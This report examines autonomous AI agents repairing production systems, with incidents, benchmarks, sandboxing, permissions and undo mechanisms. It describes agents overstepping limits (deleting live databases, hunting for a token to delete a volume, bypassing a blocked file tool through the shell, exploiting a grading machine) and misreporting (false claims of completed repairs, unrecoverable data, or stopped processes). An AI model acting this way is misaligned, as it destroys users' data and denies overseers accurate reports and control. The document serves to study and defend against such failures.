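In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's app-building agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze when it was supposed to change nothing. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin's screenshots show that the agent had run a database command without permission because the database "appeared empty". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. He said that an agent working in development should never be able to delete production data, and introduced an automatic separation between development and production.

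The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data that was still there. Incorrect reports like this are a particular problem in autonomous mode, because an engineer who arrives afterward first learns about the damage from the agent's report.

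Amazon disputes the cause of a 13-hour outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that AWS engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

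Both explanations can be true. The permissions explain how an engineer or agent could delete the environment, but not why deleting it seemed a good solution. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro made that choice. The company has since required a second person to review production access, but this would catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's, so it doesn't favor either explanation. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon agent. Amazon calls the claim that this second outage affected AWS "entirely false".

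People had started the agents at Replit and AWS too. The AWS case comes closest to autonomous mode, since a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". All three incidents are therefore only indirect evidence about event triggers. It is still reasonable to apply them to triggers, because a trigger mainly changes who is watching and doesn't improve the model's judgement about which disk to delete.

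### How a repair goes wrong

PocketOS and Replit both lost production data to agents that were working on test versions. Test and production systems often look almost identical from a terminal. If an alert came from the database server's standby copy, an agent might log in to the main server instead and find the same directories there.

Another common error is to treat a symptom as the cause. Replit's agent saw an empty database and changed it instead of finding out why it was empty. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) inject faults into live test systems and ask agents to diagnose and repair them. In one similar case, a machine intermittently failed to read data from its disk. They tested Stratus (a research system for operations work) and Anthropic's Claude Code on this fault three times. In every run, the agent blamed the application's error handling and did not propose the standard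 tools for checking a disk's health.

A disk that is 95% full is also a symptom of an underlying problem, such as a program that writes a gigabyte a minute. Deleting files clears the alert but doesn't stop the program, and the agent may delete the logs that would have identified it.

An agent can also go beyond its task in order to finish it. The PocketOS agent had no token for deleting the volume, so it searched for one and found it. An engineer without that permission would probably have asked first. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro did something similar at AWS by rebuilding a whole environment to make a limited change. In both cases the larger action would have solved the immediate problem, which may be why the agent chose it.

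When alerts start agents, one repair can also trigger the next. This did not happen in the three incidents, but it could easily happen on the database server. Suppose the monitoring program sends alerts when the disk is 95%, 97% and 99% full, and each alert opens a new session with no record of the others. The agent finds 20 gigabytes of old logs that look safe to remove. As a precaution, it leaves the deletion to an engineer and backs up the logs, but to the same disk. Each session takes three minutes, during which the disk also gains its usual three gigabytes.

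| Minutes after the first alert | What happens | Disk used, of 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The 95% alert starts an agent | 950 |
| 3 | The agent has made its copy, and the 97% alert starts another agent | 973 |
| 6 | That agent has made the same copy, and the 99% alert starts a third | 996 |
| About 8 | The next copy fills the disk and the database crashes | 1,000 |

Without any agent, the disk would have lasted 50 minutes. Allowing only one session per incident would have prevented the loop, as would a shared memory. An approval gate for deletions would not have helped, because no agent deleted anything. Few people would list copying a file as a high-impact command.

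Clark and colleagues also tested agents on failures that sustain themselves. In one, programs waited only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retried up to 30 times. After a brief overload, the retries alone kept the system overloaded. At 3,000 requests per second, such settings can produce up to 93,000 attempts per second. No agent identified both of the conditions that together caused failures of this kind. An agent that responds to a retry storm with tests and restarts may add to the load.

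### Tests that count only the repair

Benchmarks provide a known number of attempts, which incident reports can't, but the earlier ones had weak definitions of success. AIOpsLab (2025) counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench (2025) does so if the alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a simple loop of restarts can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. A company that judges its agent by how many alerts clear would also count such restarts as repairs.

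SREGym, Clark and colleagues' own benchmark, has 90 problems and checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. The agents repaired 40% to 79% of the problems and correctly diagnosed 38% to 73%, depending on the agent and the model. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have since been superseded.

The agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands on average before making a change, but they tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for. When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless background disturbances, like those that occur all day in a production system, every combination of agent and model became worse at diagnosis, by between 2 and 11 percentage points. Some agents found evidence of the real fault and dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

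Results also depended heavily on the kind of failure. On problems taken from the older benchmarks, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 61% of runs without background disturbances. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as faulty hardware or several faults at once, it did so in 28%. The scores of the other agents that had done well on the older problems fell even further. This is a problem for critical systems, whose operators usually have scripts for familiar failures and would want an agent for the unfamiliar ones.

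Agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of the cases they misdiagnosed. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a familiar fix, and sometimes they saw that the fault persisted and tried something else. This supports giving an agent a shell, because an agent that can only send a request to fixed code and then stop couldn't try again.

But each attempt changes the system. Without background disturbances, Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.9 when it was right. Stratus can undo its failed attempts, and Clark and colleagues credit this for its high repair rate. An agent in an ordinary root shell has no general way to undo its commands. SREGym doesn't measure collateral damage, so an agent could pass after breaking something the benchmark didn't check.

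### Tests that also count side effects

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 repair tasks and checked what else the agents had changed. Each task took place in a working chat, shopping or business administration system with steady traffic, and the agent had an hour and limited permissions. To pass, it had to restore the service with a lasting fix and leave protected data and unrelated settings alone. Across 3,000 runs, the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

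In 448 runs (15%), the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. Fu and colleagues had detailed records for 439 of these runs. In 261 of those 439, the agent altered a part of the system other than the faulty one, and in 51 it altered protected settings of a PostgreSQL server. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one agent used a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the grading machine.

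A forbidden change isn't always harmful, and the agents may not have known that a setting was off limits, because they couldn't see the checks. The figure still gives some idea of when acting at once makes sense. In the earlier example, waiting for approval cost $20,000. If all of these changes were harmful and a reviewer would have caught every one, acting at once would be cheaper only if the average loss were below about $130,000. If one change in ten was harmful, the limit would be about $1.3 million. A bad restart would probably cost much less than that, but losing a customer database could cost more.

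Many agents failed after they had found the right repair. Of the 1,638 runs in which the agent took every action in the reference solution, 672 failed. In 340, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. Another 329 failed a safety check, often because the agent changed a setting again after correcting it, for example by raising the number of database connections past the safe maximum. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to know when to stop. More reasoning barely helped. For the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be chance, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

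The agents' own reports were no more reliable than the one Lemkin received. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs. They declared the work complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An engineer who relied on such a report would leave a fault in the system. In 782 runs, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next occurrence of whatever had triggered the fault. With an event trigger, the returning fault would set off another alert and another unsupervised run.

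Fu and colleagues cite three other studies from 2026. DBA-Bench tested repairs on live PostgreSQL databases and compared automated systems with human database administrators. R2Act examined what models do after a correct diagnosis. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents vague instructions for operations work. The results of these three studies can be considered alongside those of the UK AI Security Institute's July tests.

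| Test | Conditions | Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-Arena | Repair tasks with limited permissions | Agent changed a setting it was not permitted to change | 15% of runs |
| Ji and colleagues | Vague operations instructions | Agent overstepped the limits on its actions | 56–68% of runs |
| R2Act | Correctly diagnosed incidents | Model chose an invalid recovery action | 40–62% of incidents |
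| DBA-Bench | Live PostgreSQL databases | Safe repair | Best automated system 17.9%, human administrators 93.4% |
| AI Security Institute | Internet access allowed, some safeguards off | Agent took an unauthorised action against real projects or people | 10 of 122 runs (8%) |

These percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged, and the lowest doesn't necessarily belong to the safest agent. They do all show that unrequested or unsuitable actions are common under test conditions. The gap between 15% and 56–68% may partly reflect permissions, since Incident-Arena gave its agents few ways to do damage, and it may also reflect the instructions. An operator who writes a saved assignment months before the alert is likely to leave something vague, so Ji and colleagues' result is a particular concern for event triggers.

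R2Act found that the model often picks the wrong remedy even when its diagnosis is right. This is a problem for designs in which an agent diagnoses the fault and prewritten code carries out the remedy. A catalogue of permitted actions only limits the damage a wrong choice can do.

### 188 cases out of how many?

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, so PocketOS was not an isolated case. Cyera is a security company that sells products for controlling agents, which gives it an interest in a long list. The list can't show how likely an agent is to cause damage, because that also depends on how many runs caused none. If the 188 cases came from a million runs, agents did damage about once in 5,300 runs; if they came from a billion, about once in 5.3 million. The first rate would rule out unreviewed use on most critical systems,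 while the second might be better than a human could achieve.

The number of cases is also uncertain. The public learned of the PocketOS and Replit deletions because angry customers wrote about them, and of the Kiro outage because employees talked to a newspaper. If a company's agent deletes something and an engineer quietly restores it from a backup, no list of incidents will include it. But the attention a single dramatic case attracts can make the problem look more common than it is.

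Benchmarks have a known number of runs, but their rates don't transfer to production. Their designers choose difficult faults, while many real alerts have a simple cause or clear by themselves. Neither SREGym nor Incident-Arena includes a case in which the right response is to change nothing. That may be the most common case for an agent that starts on every alert. An agent that always looks for something to repair could do harm in such cases, and neither benchmark would detect it.

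An operator also needs the human error rate to judge whether agents are worse than human engineers. People make the same kinds of mistake. For example, some PostgreSQL users deleted the write-ahead log because of its name. DBA-Bench's comparison strongly favours humans, but an engineer woken at 3 a.m. may not perform as well as the administrators in a test. A fair comparison would give similar alerts to agents and on-call engineers, then count the harmful changes each group made and measure the damage. It would have to include runs in which nothing went wrong, and enough runs to reveal rare disasters.

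Large cloud companies are in the best position to compare how often people and agents cause damage, because they keep records of the changes both make to production. Microsoft has published how many incidents its agent processed, but not how many the agent made worse. Amazon said after the Kiro outage that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish a count of mistakes made with or without them.

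## What sandboxes, permissions and undo can contain

An operator can limit the damage from one mistake even without reliable figures on how often agents damage production systems. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage a wrong action can do with the authority it has. In the earlier comparison of acting at once with waiting for approval, reducing the possible loss from $5 million to $100,000 raised the threshold from 0.4% to 20%. An operator who can keep the loss to $100,000, whatever the model does, needs to know much less about the model.

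A sandbox could provide such a guarantee by limiting what the agent's commands can reach, or permissions could provide it by limiting what the commands can do there. An operator can also try to reverse any damage.

### The layers of a sandbox

Namespaces are one of several ways that Linux, which runs on most servers, can confine a program. They give the program its own view of part of the system, such as the directory tree, the list of running programs or the network. If the operator leaves the database's files out of that view, no command the agent runs can name or delete them. Docker and similar container software rely on namespaces. But namespaces don't protect anything the operator includes in the view, and all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container.

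Control groups limit how much processor time and memory a set of programs can use, and how many programs it can start. They would keep an agent's search through the logs from taking the processor time and memory the database needs. They can also slow down disk traffic, but they don't limit disk space. In the loop of alerts described in the last section, each agent copied 20 gigabytes of logs onto a nearly full disk, and could have done so without exceeding its control group's limits. A disk quota, a separate limit on how much an account can store, would have stopped the copying.

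A program makes system calls to the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network. A system-call filter can block whole types of these calls, such as those that attach a disk or load code into the kernel, which few repairs need. But deleting a stale log uses the same call as deleting a database's write-ahead log, and Linux's standard filter can't distinguish the two because it receives only the memory address of the file's name, not the name itself.

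File-access rules distinguish between files, but under Linux's ordinary permissions, the right to delete a file comes from the directory it is in. This matters when freeing space on a full disk. An account that can write to the log files but not to their directory can empty every log but can't delete any of them. Compression creates a new file and removes the original, so an account that can compress logs directly can also delete them. Ordinary permissions don't restrict root, although stricter systems such as SELinux can.

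A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that breaks out of a container inside it still has to defeat the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. This boundary is stronger than a container's, but usually slower and more expensive. It doesn't stop a request that the agent sends over the network with a valid password.

Outbound network limits address that gap by allowing connections only to named destinations. They stop an agent from sending data to an unlisted server, but not from misusing a permitted one. In Guan's test on GitHub, both the attacker's instruction and the stolen key passed through a service the agent needed for its work.

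Filters that allow or block shell commands based on their text have repeatedly proved incomplete. In 2026, agents also escaped test environments their developers had set up to isolate them.

### Repairs happen inside the boundary

Even a perfect sandbox protects only what is outside it. A sandbox suits a coding agent, which can work on a copy of the code and damage nothing else until somebody accepts its changes. But a repair agent has to change the live system, because compressing logs on a copy of the database server doesn't stop the real disk from filling up.

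The operator therefore has to put part of the production system inside the sandbox, where the agent can damage it. An agent with access only to the log directory can't harm the customer records, but it also can't repair a fault in the database. As the agent is given more kinds of faults to fix, the sandbox has to include more of the system, until it contains most of what the operator wanted to protect.

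A sandbox can still block access to things that no repair requires. An agent fixing a full disk doesn't need access to the backups, the audit records, other servers or the settings that define its own permissions. At PocketOS, keeping the backups out of the agent's reach wouldn't have saved the live database, but it would have made the loss much smaller.

The operator can also have the agent try its repair on a clone of the server first. If the repair works, a fixed script repeats the recorded steps on the original. This catches commands that fail outright, but it reveals less about faults that depend on real traffic, such as a retry storm, because nobody is using the clone.

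### Checks that cover only one tool

Developers often put a boundary in the wrong place. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks AI agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. The researchers found 11 that work in essentially the same way and 65 that are missing, mostly protections such as quotas, separate privilege levels and the ability to cancel a half-finished change. Most of these findings rest on documentation and source code, but the researchers also tested 25 of the mechanisms on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They ran the agents without an interactive user, as an alert would.

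In one test, an agent in Gemini CLI had to write a file outside its project directory while in bypass mode, in which it doesn't ask for approval. The file tool blocked such writes, but the shell tool had no such check. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Nobody had attacked the agent, which was trying to complete its assigned task.

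The same weakness affected network access. Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination when the agent uses their built-in tool to fetch web pages, but a shell command could reach an internal server in all three products. When a real model controlled the agent, Codex CLI's agent reached the server in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's behavior rather than to any barrier. Five runs are too few to estimate rates precisely. They calculate that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

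Codex CLI's default mode takes a better approach by using a sandbox that the kernel enforces. The kernel applies its rules to the agent's process and every program that process starts, so the agent can't avoid them by changing tools. Li and colleagues judge defences by three criteria that James Anderson set out in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. Every access must pass through the check, the controlled program must be unable to alter the check, and the check must be simple enough to verify. A sandbox on the host meets all three criteria, while instructions in a prompt meet none.

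Such a sandbox surrounds the whole agent without dividing it internally. In all 45 runs of these tests where an agent started a helper agent, the helper could write outside the project directory if and only if its parent could. In bypass mode, all three products also let the agent edit its own settings file.

Pirch and colleagues found a related flaw in OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one that Nvidia designed to wrap an existing agent in a secure environment. All four check file access with the same privileges they use to process incoming messages, so the check is no better protected than the part of the agent that reads text from strangers. Errors in the surrounding program can also defeat a sound sandbox. Zhang and colleagues, who collected 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw's source code, give the example of a dispatcher (the component that starts tools) that looks up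 a tool's location outside the sandbox.

Operators should test a limit through the shell to find out whether it is real. If it doesn't hold there, it only restricts an agent that happens to use the tool that enforces it.

### Permissions for a single alert

In the live system, the limits have to come from the agent's permission scope, meaning the actions and resources its credentials allow. The operating system or cloud provider checks these permissions on every command, regardless of which tool sent it.

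Operators often run all their automation under one account, so an agent started by a disk alert also has the rights needed for the nightly backup and the software release. Giving each trigger a separate identity avoids this and lets engineers see in the server's records which trigger caused a change. The identities have to be separate operating system users, not just different names in the agent's settings. Li and colleagues found that under all three products, a process could read secrets belonging to another process of the same user. When asked to print such a secret, Codex CLI's agent did so in all five runs and Claude Code's agent in four of five.

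Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent or a thief can do damage with them. If the disk-alert account receives a new key for each incident and the key expires after 15 minutes, a copy left in a log won't work the next day. But expiry does little against fast mistakes such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Resource-level rights limit the agent to changing a particular disk or directory. The right to delete should be granted separately, because many repairs need to create or enlarge something but few need to delete anything. As the compression example shows, Linux can't always allow other changes while blocking deletion for an account with a shell. The operator can instead let the agent start a small program that compresses old logs under its own separate account, which amounts to one entry from the fixed-action catalogue.

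Finally, caps on the rate of changes and the number of targets limit how far one misreading can spread. Suppose a false alert reaches 1,000 servers at 3 a.m. and an engineer reads the first report at 8. If the agent's account can change only ten servers an hour, the mistake affects at most 50 by then. A separate program has to keep the count, because each alert may open a new session with no record of the others.

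For the database server, the account that the disk alert uses might have these rights:

| Task | What the account may do | Limit | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Read program logs, and the names and sizes of all files | Credential expires after 15 minutes | Customer records and stored passwords |
| Compress old logs | Start one fixed program, which has its own account | Once an hour | Direct write access to the log directory |
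| Enlarge the disk | Enlarge the disk that raised the alert | 30% at a time, once a day, never above 2 terabytes | Creating, detaching or deleting any disk |
| Prepare for undo | Create a snapshot of that disk | One per incident | Deleting a snapshot or sharing it with another account |
| Report | Write to the on-call engineer | Ten messages per incident | Every other address |
| Delete a file | Request it; a fixed program deletes the file after approval | One file per approval | The write-ahead log, even with approval |

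The agent can keep a shell under this scheme if every command it types runs with these rights. It can then investigate in ways nobody planned, which the catalogue alone doesn't allow, while its changes stay within known bounds.

An engineer checking such a table should look for the worst sequence of permitted actions rather than the worst single action. Without the 2-terabyte ceiling, for example, an agent could enlarge a one-terabyte disk by 30% every day, to 6.3 terabytes after a week, and AWS doesn't let anyone shrink a disk. The agent could also copy something confidential from a log into its report. With the limits in place, the likely worst case is a larger bill and an embarrassing message to an engineer.

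The table also has a drawback. If the disk is filling because a second database server has stopped collecting the write-ahead log, the agent's account can't disconnect that server. After the first such incident, somebody will suggest adding that permission, and after the next they'll suggest another. Unless the operator also removes permissions the agent hasn't used, the account will gradually gain nearly as much access as root.

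### The change that would have stopped the PocketOS deletion

The deletion at PocketOS is a good test of these controls, because the agent needed just one request and one token.

| Change | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A token that works only for web domains | Yes, because Railway would have refused the request |
| A sandbox that hides files unrelated to the task | Yes, unless the agent could find another token |
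| A network rule that blocks Railway | Yes, but it would also have blocked legitimate work there |
| A token that expires after an hour | Only if it had already expired |
| A limit of one deletion an hour | No, because the agent sent only one |
| A virtual machine around the agent | No, because the request went over the network |
| A 48-hour delay before deletions become final | No, but the customer could have reversed it |

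The narrower token is the best single change. It would have worked even if nobody had predicted that the agent would look for credentials, and no matter which file held the token. PocketOS had created the token to manage domains, so the company would have lost nothing from the restriction. The delay is almost as good, and Railway already offered it to people who deleted a volume through the dashboard. It would also have protected against an agent that was allowed to delete volumes but chose the wrong one.

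### Snapshots and staged rollout

A permitted action can still be wrong, so an operator also needs a way to undo it. A snapshot records a disk's contents at one moment. Most storage systems do this by keeping the old version of a block of data when a program overwrites it, rather than by copying the whole disk. Restoring the snapshot brings those old blocks back.

*Parallax (2026)* proposes automatically taking a copy before any action that would overwrite or delete something, much as databases log a change before making it. Every action within the part of the system that it controls could then be undone. This depends on recognising which actions are destructive, a difficulty that approval gates also face. If the software classes a harmful command as harmless, it takes no copy.

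Undo is difficult when the problem is a full disk, because the repair is meant to remove data. On file systems such as ZFS and Btrfs, deleting a file frees no space as long as a snapshot on the same disk still contains it, so the copy has to be stored elsewhere. Moving the 347 gigabytes that Mukkolakkal's agent deleted would have taken about 29 minutes at 200 megabytes a second. The cluster had already been unreachable for 18 hours, so another half hour would have been worth it for the chance to get the files back.

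A company with many similar servers can use a staged rollout. The agent changes one server, and fixed code waits and checks that server's health before allowing the change on ten more and then on the rest. If the first server fails, the others are unaffected. This doesn't work for a single database server, because there is no smaller group to change first. Staging also misses damage that appears late. A server can keep running after somebody deletes a write-ahead log file that it would need after a crash, so it might pass every health check for weeks.

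### A rule against making things worse

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) try to guarantee that failed repairs can be undone. Their research system, also called STRATUS and also tested in SREGym, repairs cloud services without human involvement. It uses separate agents to detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents may change anything, and ordinary code decides when each agent runs.

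The guarantee needs a measure of how bad things are. STRATUS calculates a severity score,

severity = w₁a + w₂v + w₃n,

where *a* is the number of active alerts, *v* the number of broken service commitments, *n* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. Each repair attempt then works like a database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear:

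1. The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The proof is that reading changes nothing, a successful attempt never raises severity, and a failed attempt returns the system to the state it started in. Between attempts, severity is therefore never higher than when the incident started, a property Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. In one of their examples, an agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. STRATUS then undoes the change, and severity returns to 15.

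STRATUS allows an action only if it has a corresponding undo action. It rejects destructive commands or replaces them. For instance, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. It keeps its changes on a stack and undoes them starting with the most recent. This works well in Kubernetes, where an operator describes the desired state of the system and the software changes the system to match, so undoing a change is largely a matter of restoring the old description.

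The guarantee has important gaps, some of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

- **Users can suffer during an attempt.** In another of their examples, an upgrade begins by shutting down every copy of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11. The proof leaves out such intermediate states because the other agents can't see them, but customers can.
- **The score omits some kinds of harm.** Neither lost data nor a leaked password counts as an alert, a broken commitment or an unhealthy machine unless somebody has set up monitoring for it. An agent that restored an old copy of a database might clear every alert and lose a day's orders, and STRATUS would keep the change.
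- **Other writers don't obey the lock.** STRATUS lets only one of its agents change the system at a time. An engineer who logs in during an attempt is under no such restriction, and neither are customers placing orders.
- **Undo has to be exact.** Chen and colleagues say that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside services, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

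### Tests of undo

In tests with GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, while the next best agent solved 6. In ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), while that benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. The ITBench result is weaker than it looks, because in eight problems STRATUS relied on restarts that pass the test without fixing the defect.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what undo contributed on the 13 AIOpsLab problems.

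| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Thirteen problems are a small sample, but the difference is large. Chen and colleagues conclude that a failed repair tends to leave the system harder to fix, so the next attempt should start from a clean state. The first row also shows a risk of autonomous mode, since the agent's first plan failed in 11 of the 13 problems and its changes would have stayed on the system without undo.

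Newer models appear to need undo less. Clark and colleagues, four of whom worked on STRATUS, retested that system in SREGym with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared it with Claude Code running the same model. Claude Code's checkpoints can rewind code and conversation but not a live cluster.

| Share of problems repaired | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 problems | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All problems, with background disturbances | 61.1% | 76.3% |
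| The 13 new kinds of failure | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| New kinds of failure, with background disturbances | 30.8% | 76.9% |

Over all 90 problems, STRATUS was slightly ahead without disturbances and well behind when there were harmless ones. On the new kinds of failure, it was behind even without disturbances and further behind with them. The disturbances may have made STRATUS misjudge when to undo, since a passing alert raises the severity score just as a bad repair does, but the benchmark doesn't establish this. SREGym also doesn't measure collateral damage, so it can't show whether STRATUS did less harm when it failed, which is what an operator of a critical system would ask first.

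*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems (2026)*, a review of research on cloud reliability, finds that every production report on an operations agent comes from the company that built it. The review's evidence on STRATUS comes from benchmarks. DualLane, one of the agents in production use, had a 7.1% rate of "agent-induced errors" after more than a year. If that means one action in 14 goes wrong, its operators would need undo routinely, not just after a disaster.

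### Effects that no one can take back

*Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, distinguishes three things people call rollback. Software can restore the agent's own memory, compensate for the steps of a half-finished task, or reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey finds that rollback of any kind is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that reversing outside effects is rarer still.

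| Effect | Why restoring a snapshot doesn't help | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked password or key | Someone else has a copy | Replace it and check where anyone used it |
| A message to customers | They may have read it | Send a correction; hold future messages for a few minutes before sending |
| A physical effect, such as overdosed water that has left the plant | The water is already in the pipes | Enforce safe limits in equipment that the agent can't change |
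| Orders placed since the snapshot | Restoring removes them along with the damage | Restore to a second server and merge the records by hand |

The last row shows why an agent shouldn't restore a busy database on its own. If customers place 50 orders a minute and the agent restores a snapshot from 20 minutes ago, it erases 1,000 orders. More frequent snapshots reduce the loss but don't eliminate it.

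A second action can make up for some outside effects. A company can refund a payment, for example, although the customer has gone a day without the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)* applies an established database technique, the saga pattern, which pairs each step of a long task with one that compensates for it. Somebody classifies every action beforehand as fully, partly or not compensable, and an action that can't be compensated needs explicit authorisation. *Parallax* likewise recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. Some commands therefore still need approval, but undo can make the list of them much shorter.

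Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can also make it repeat requests to outside services. *Safe to Resume? (2026)* describes an agent that requests a new access key and then returns to an earlier checkpoint. It no longer has a record of the request, so it asks again, leaving two keys, one of which nobody is tracking. The paper finds no general mechanism that ties outside effects to an agent's checkpoints. Many services guard against repeated requests by recognising identical ones, but experiments in *ACRFence (2026)* show that agents produce different requests after a restore, which pass as new. *ACRFence* proposes using a second model to compare the requests, but this hasn't been built yet.

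On the database server, an agent restored in this way might repeat a request to enlarge the disk. The catalogue would catch the repeat because it checks the disk's current size and doesn't rely on the agent's memory.

### Jobs that outlive the session

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. Li and colleagues asked each of the three coding agents to stop a background task. Codex CLI stopped it correctly. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running in all five runs. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. An engineer who stops an agent during an incident and sees a confirmation could easily believe the danger is over.

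An operator can clean up leftover processes by running each session in its own control group, since Linux can end every process in a group at once. Ending the group doesn't stop a job that the agent has scheduled with cron. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that the scheduler starts such a job later, after the agent has exited and outside the agent's process family. Monitoring tools that follow only the agent's own processes miss the job, and records of the agent's conversation show it being created but not what it does when it runs.

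AgentLoupe has the kernel label every file the agent writes and pass the label on to any program that later opens or runs that file. In a case study, it traced a scheduled job back to the conversation that had created it. It made three test tasks take 4.5% to 8% longer. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks files and processes in a similar way without analysing the conversation, and reports a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. Both systems help an engineer find the cause of damage, but neither prevents it. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels miss a link or add a false one.

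Prevention is simpler for an agent that only repairs disks, because the operator can block its account from using the scheduler. After each session, a fixed program can compare the server's scheduled jobs, startup scripts, user accounts and access keys with a list made beforehand, and alert an engineer to anything new.

These checks matter even when an agent behaves helpfully, because it might sensibly respond to a disk that keeps filling by scheduling a recurring clean-up job. Suppose the job empties a directory every night, and two months later an engineer starts using that directory for invoices. The job deletes the invoices that night, even though the agent is no longer running and its credential has expired. A command that creates a scheduled job should therefore count as high-impact, even if the job's first run would be harmless.

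## Whether a human or a second model catches a bad command

Classing a scheduled clean-up job as high-impact only ensures that somebody reviews it. The review helps if the reviewer notices that the job will keep deleting files nobody has checked, but a reviewer who approves everything delays the job without making it safer.

### How often people approve

Users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users accept prompts without reading them, though it also thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands.

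If most commands are safe, a high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 commands are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all commands, and one who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. Someone who approves 97% rejects 30 of every 1,000 commands, which could include both harmful ones or neither. Judging reviewers requires knowing how many of the harmful commands they approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

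Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they show that people do push back when they can read what the agent intends to do, and not just a shell command.

Many developers also say they approve agents' actions without reading them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one of seven types of action. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve some type of action without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others), and the difference could be due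 to chance.

Most worryingly, the 65 developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. This may be because they see more prompts, and the survey relies on volunteers' self-reports. Still, it offers no evidence that people approve actions more carefully when a system is dangerous.

### Testers and a dangerous command

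To measure how many harmful commands people approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did not run anything dangerous.

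Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Auto mode, a setting in which a second model reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

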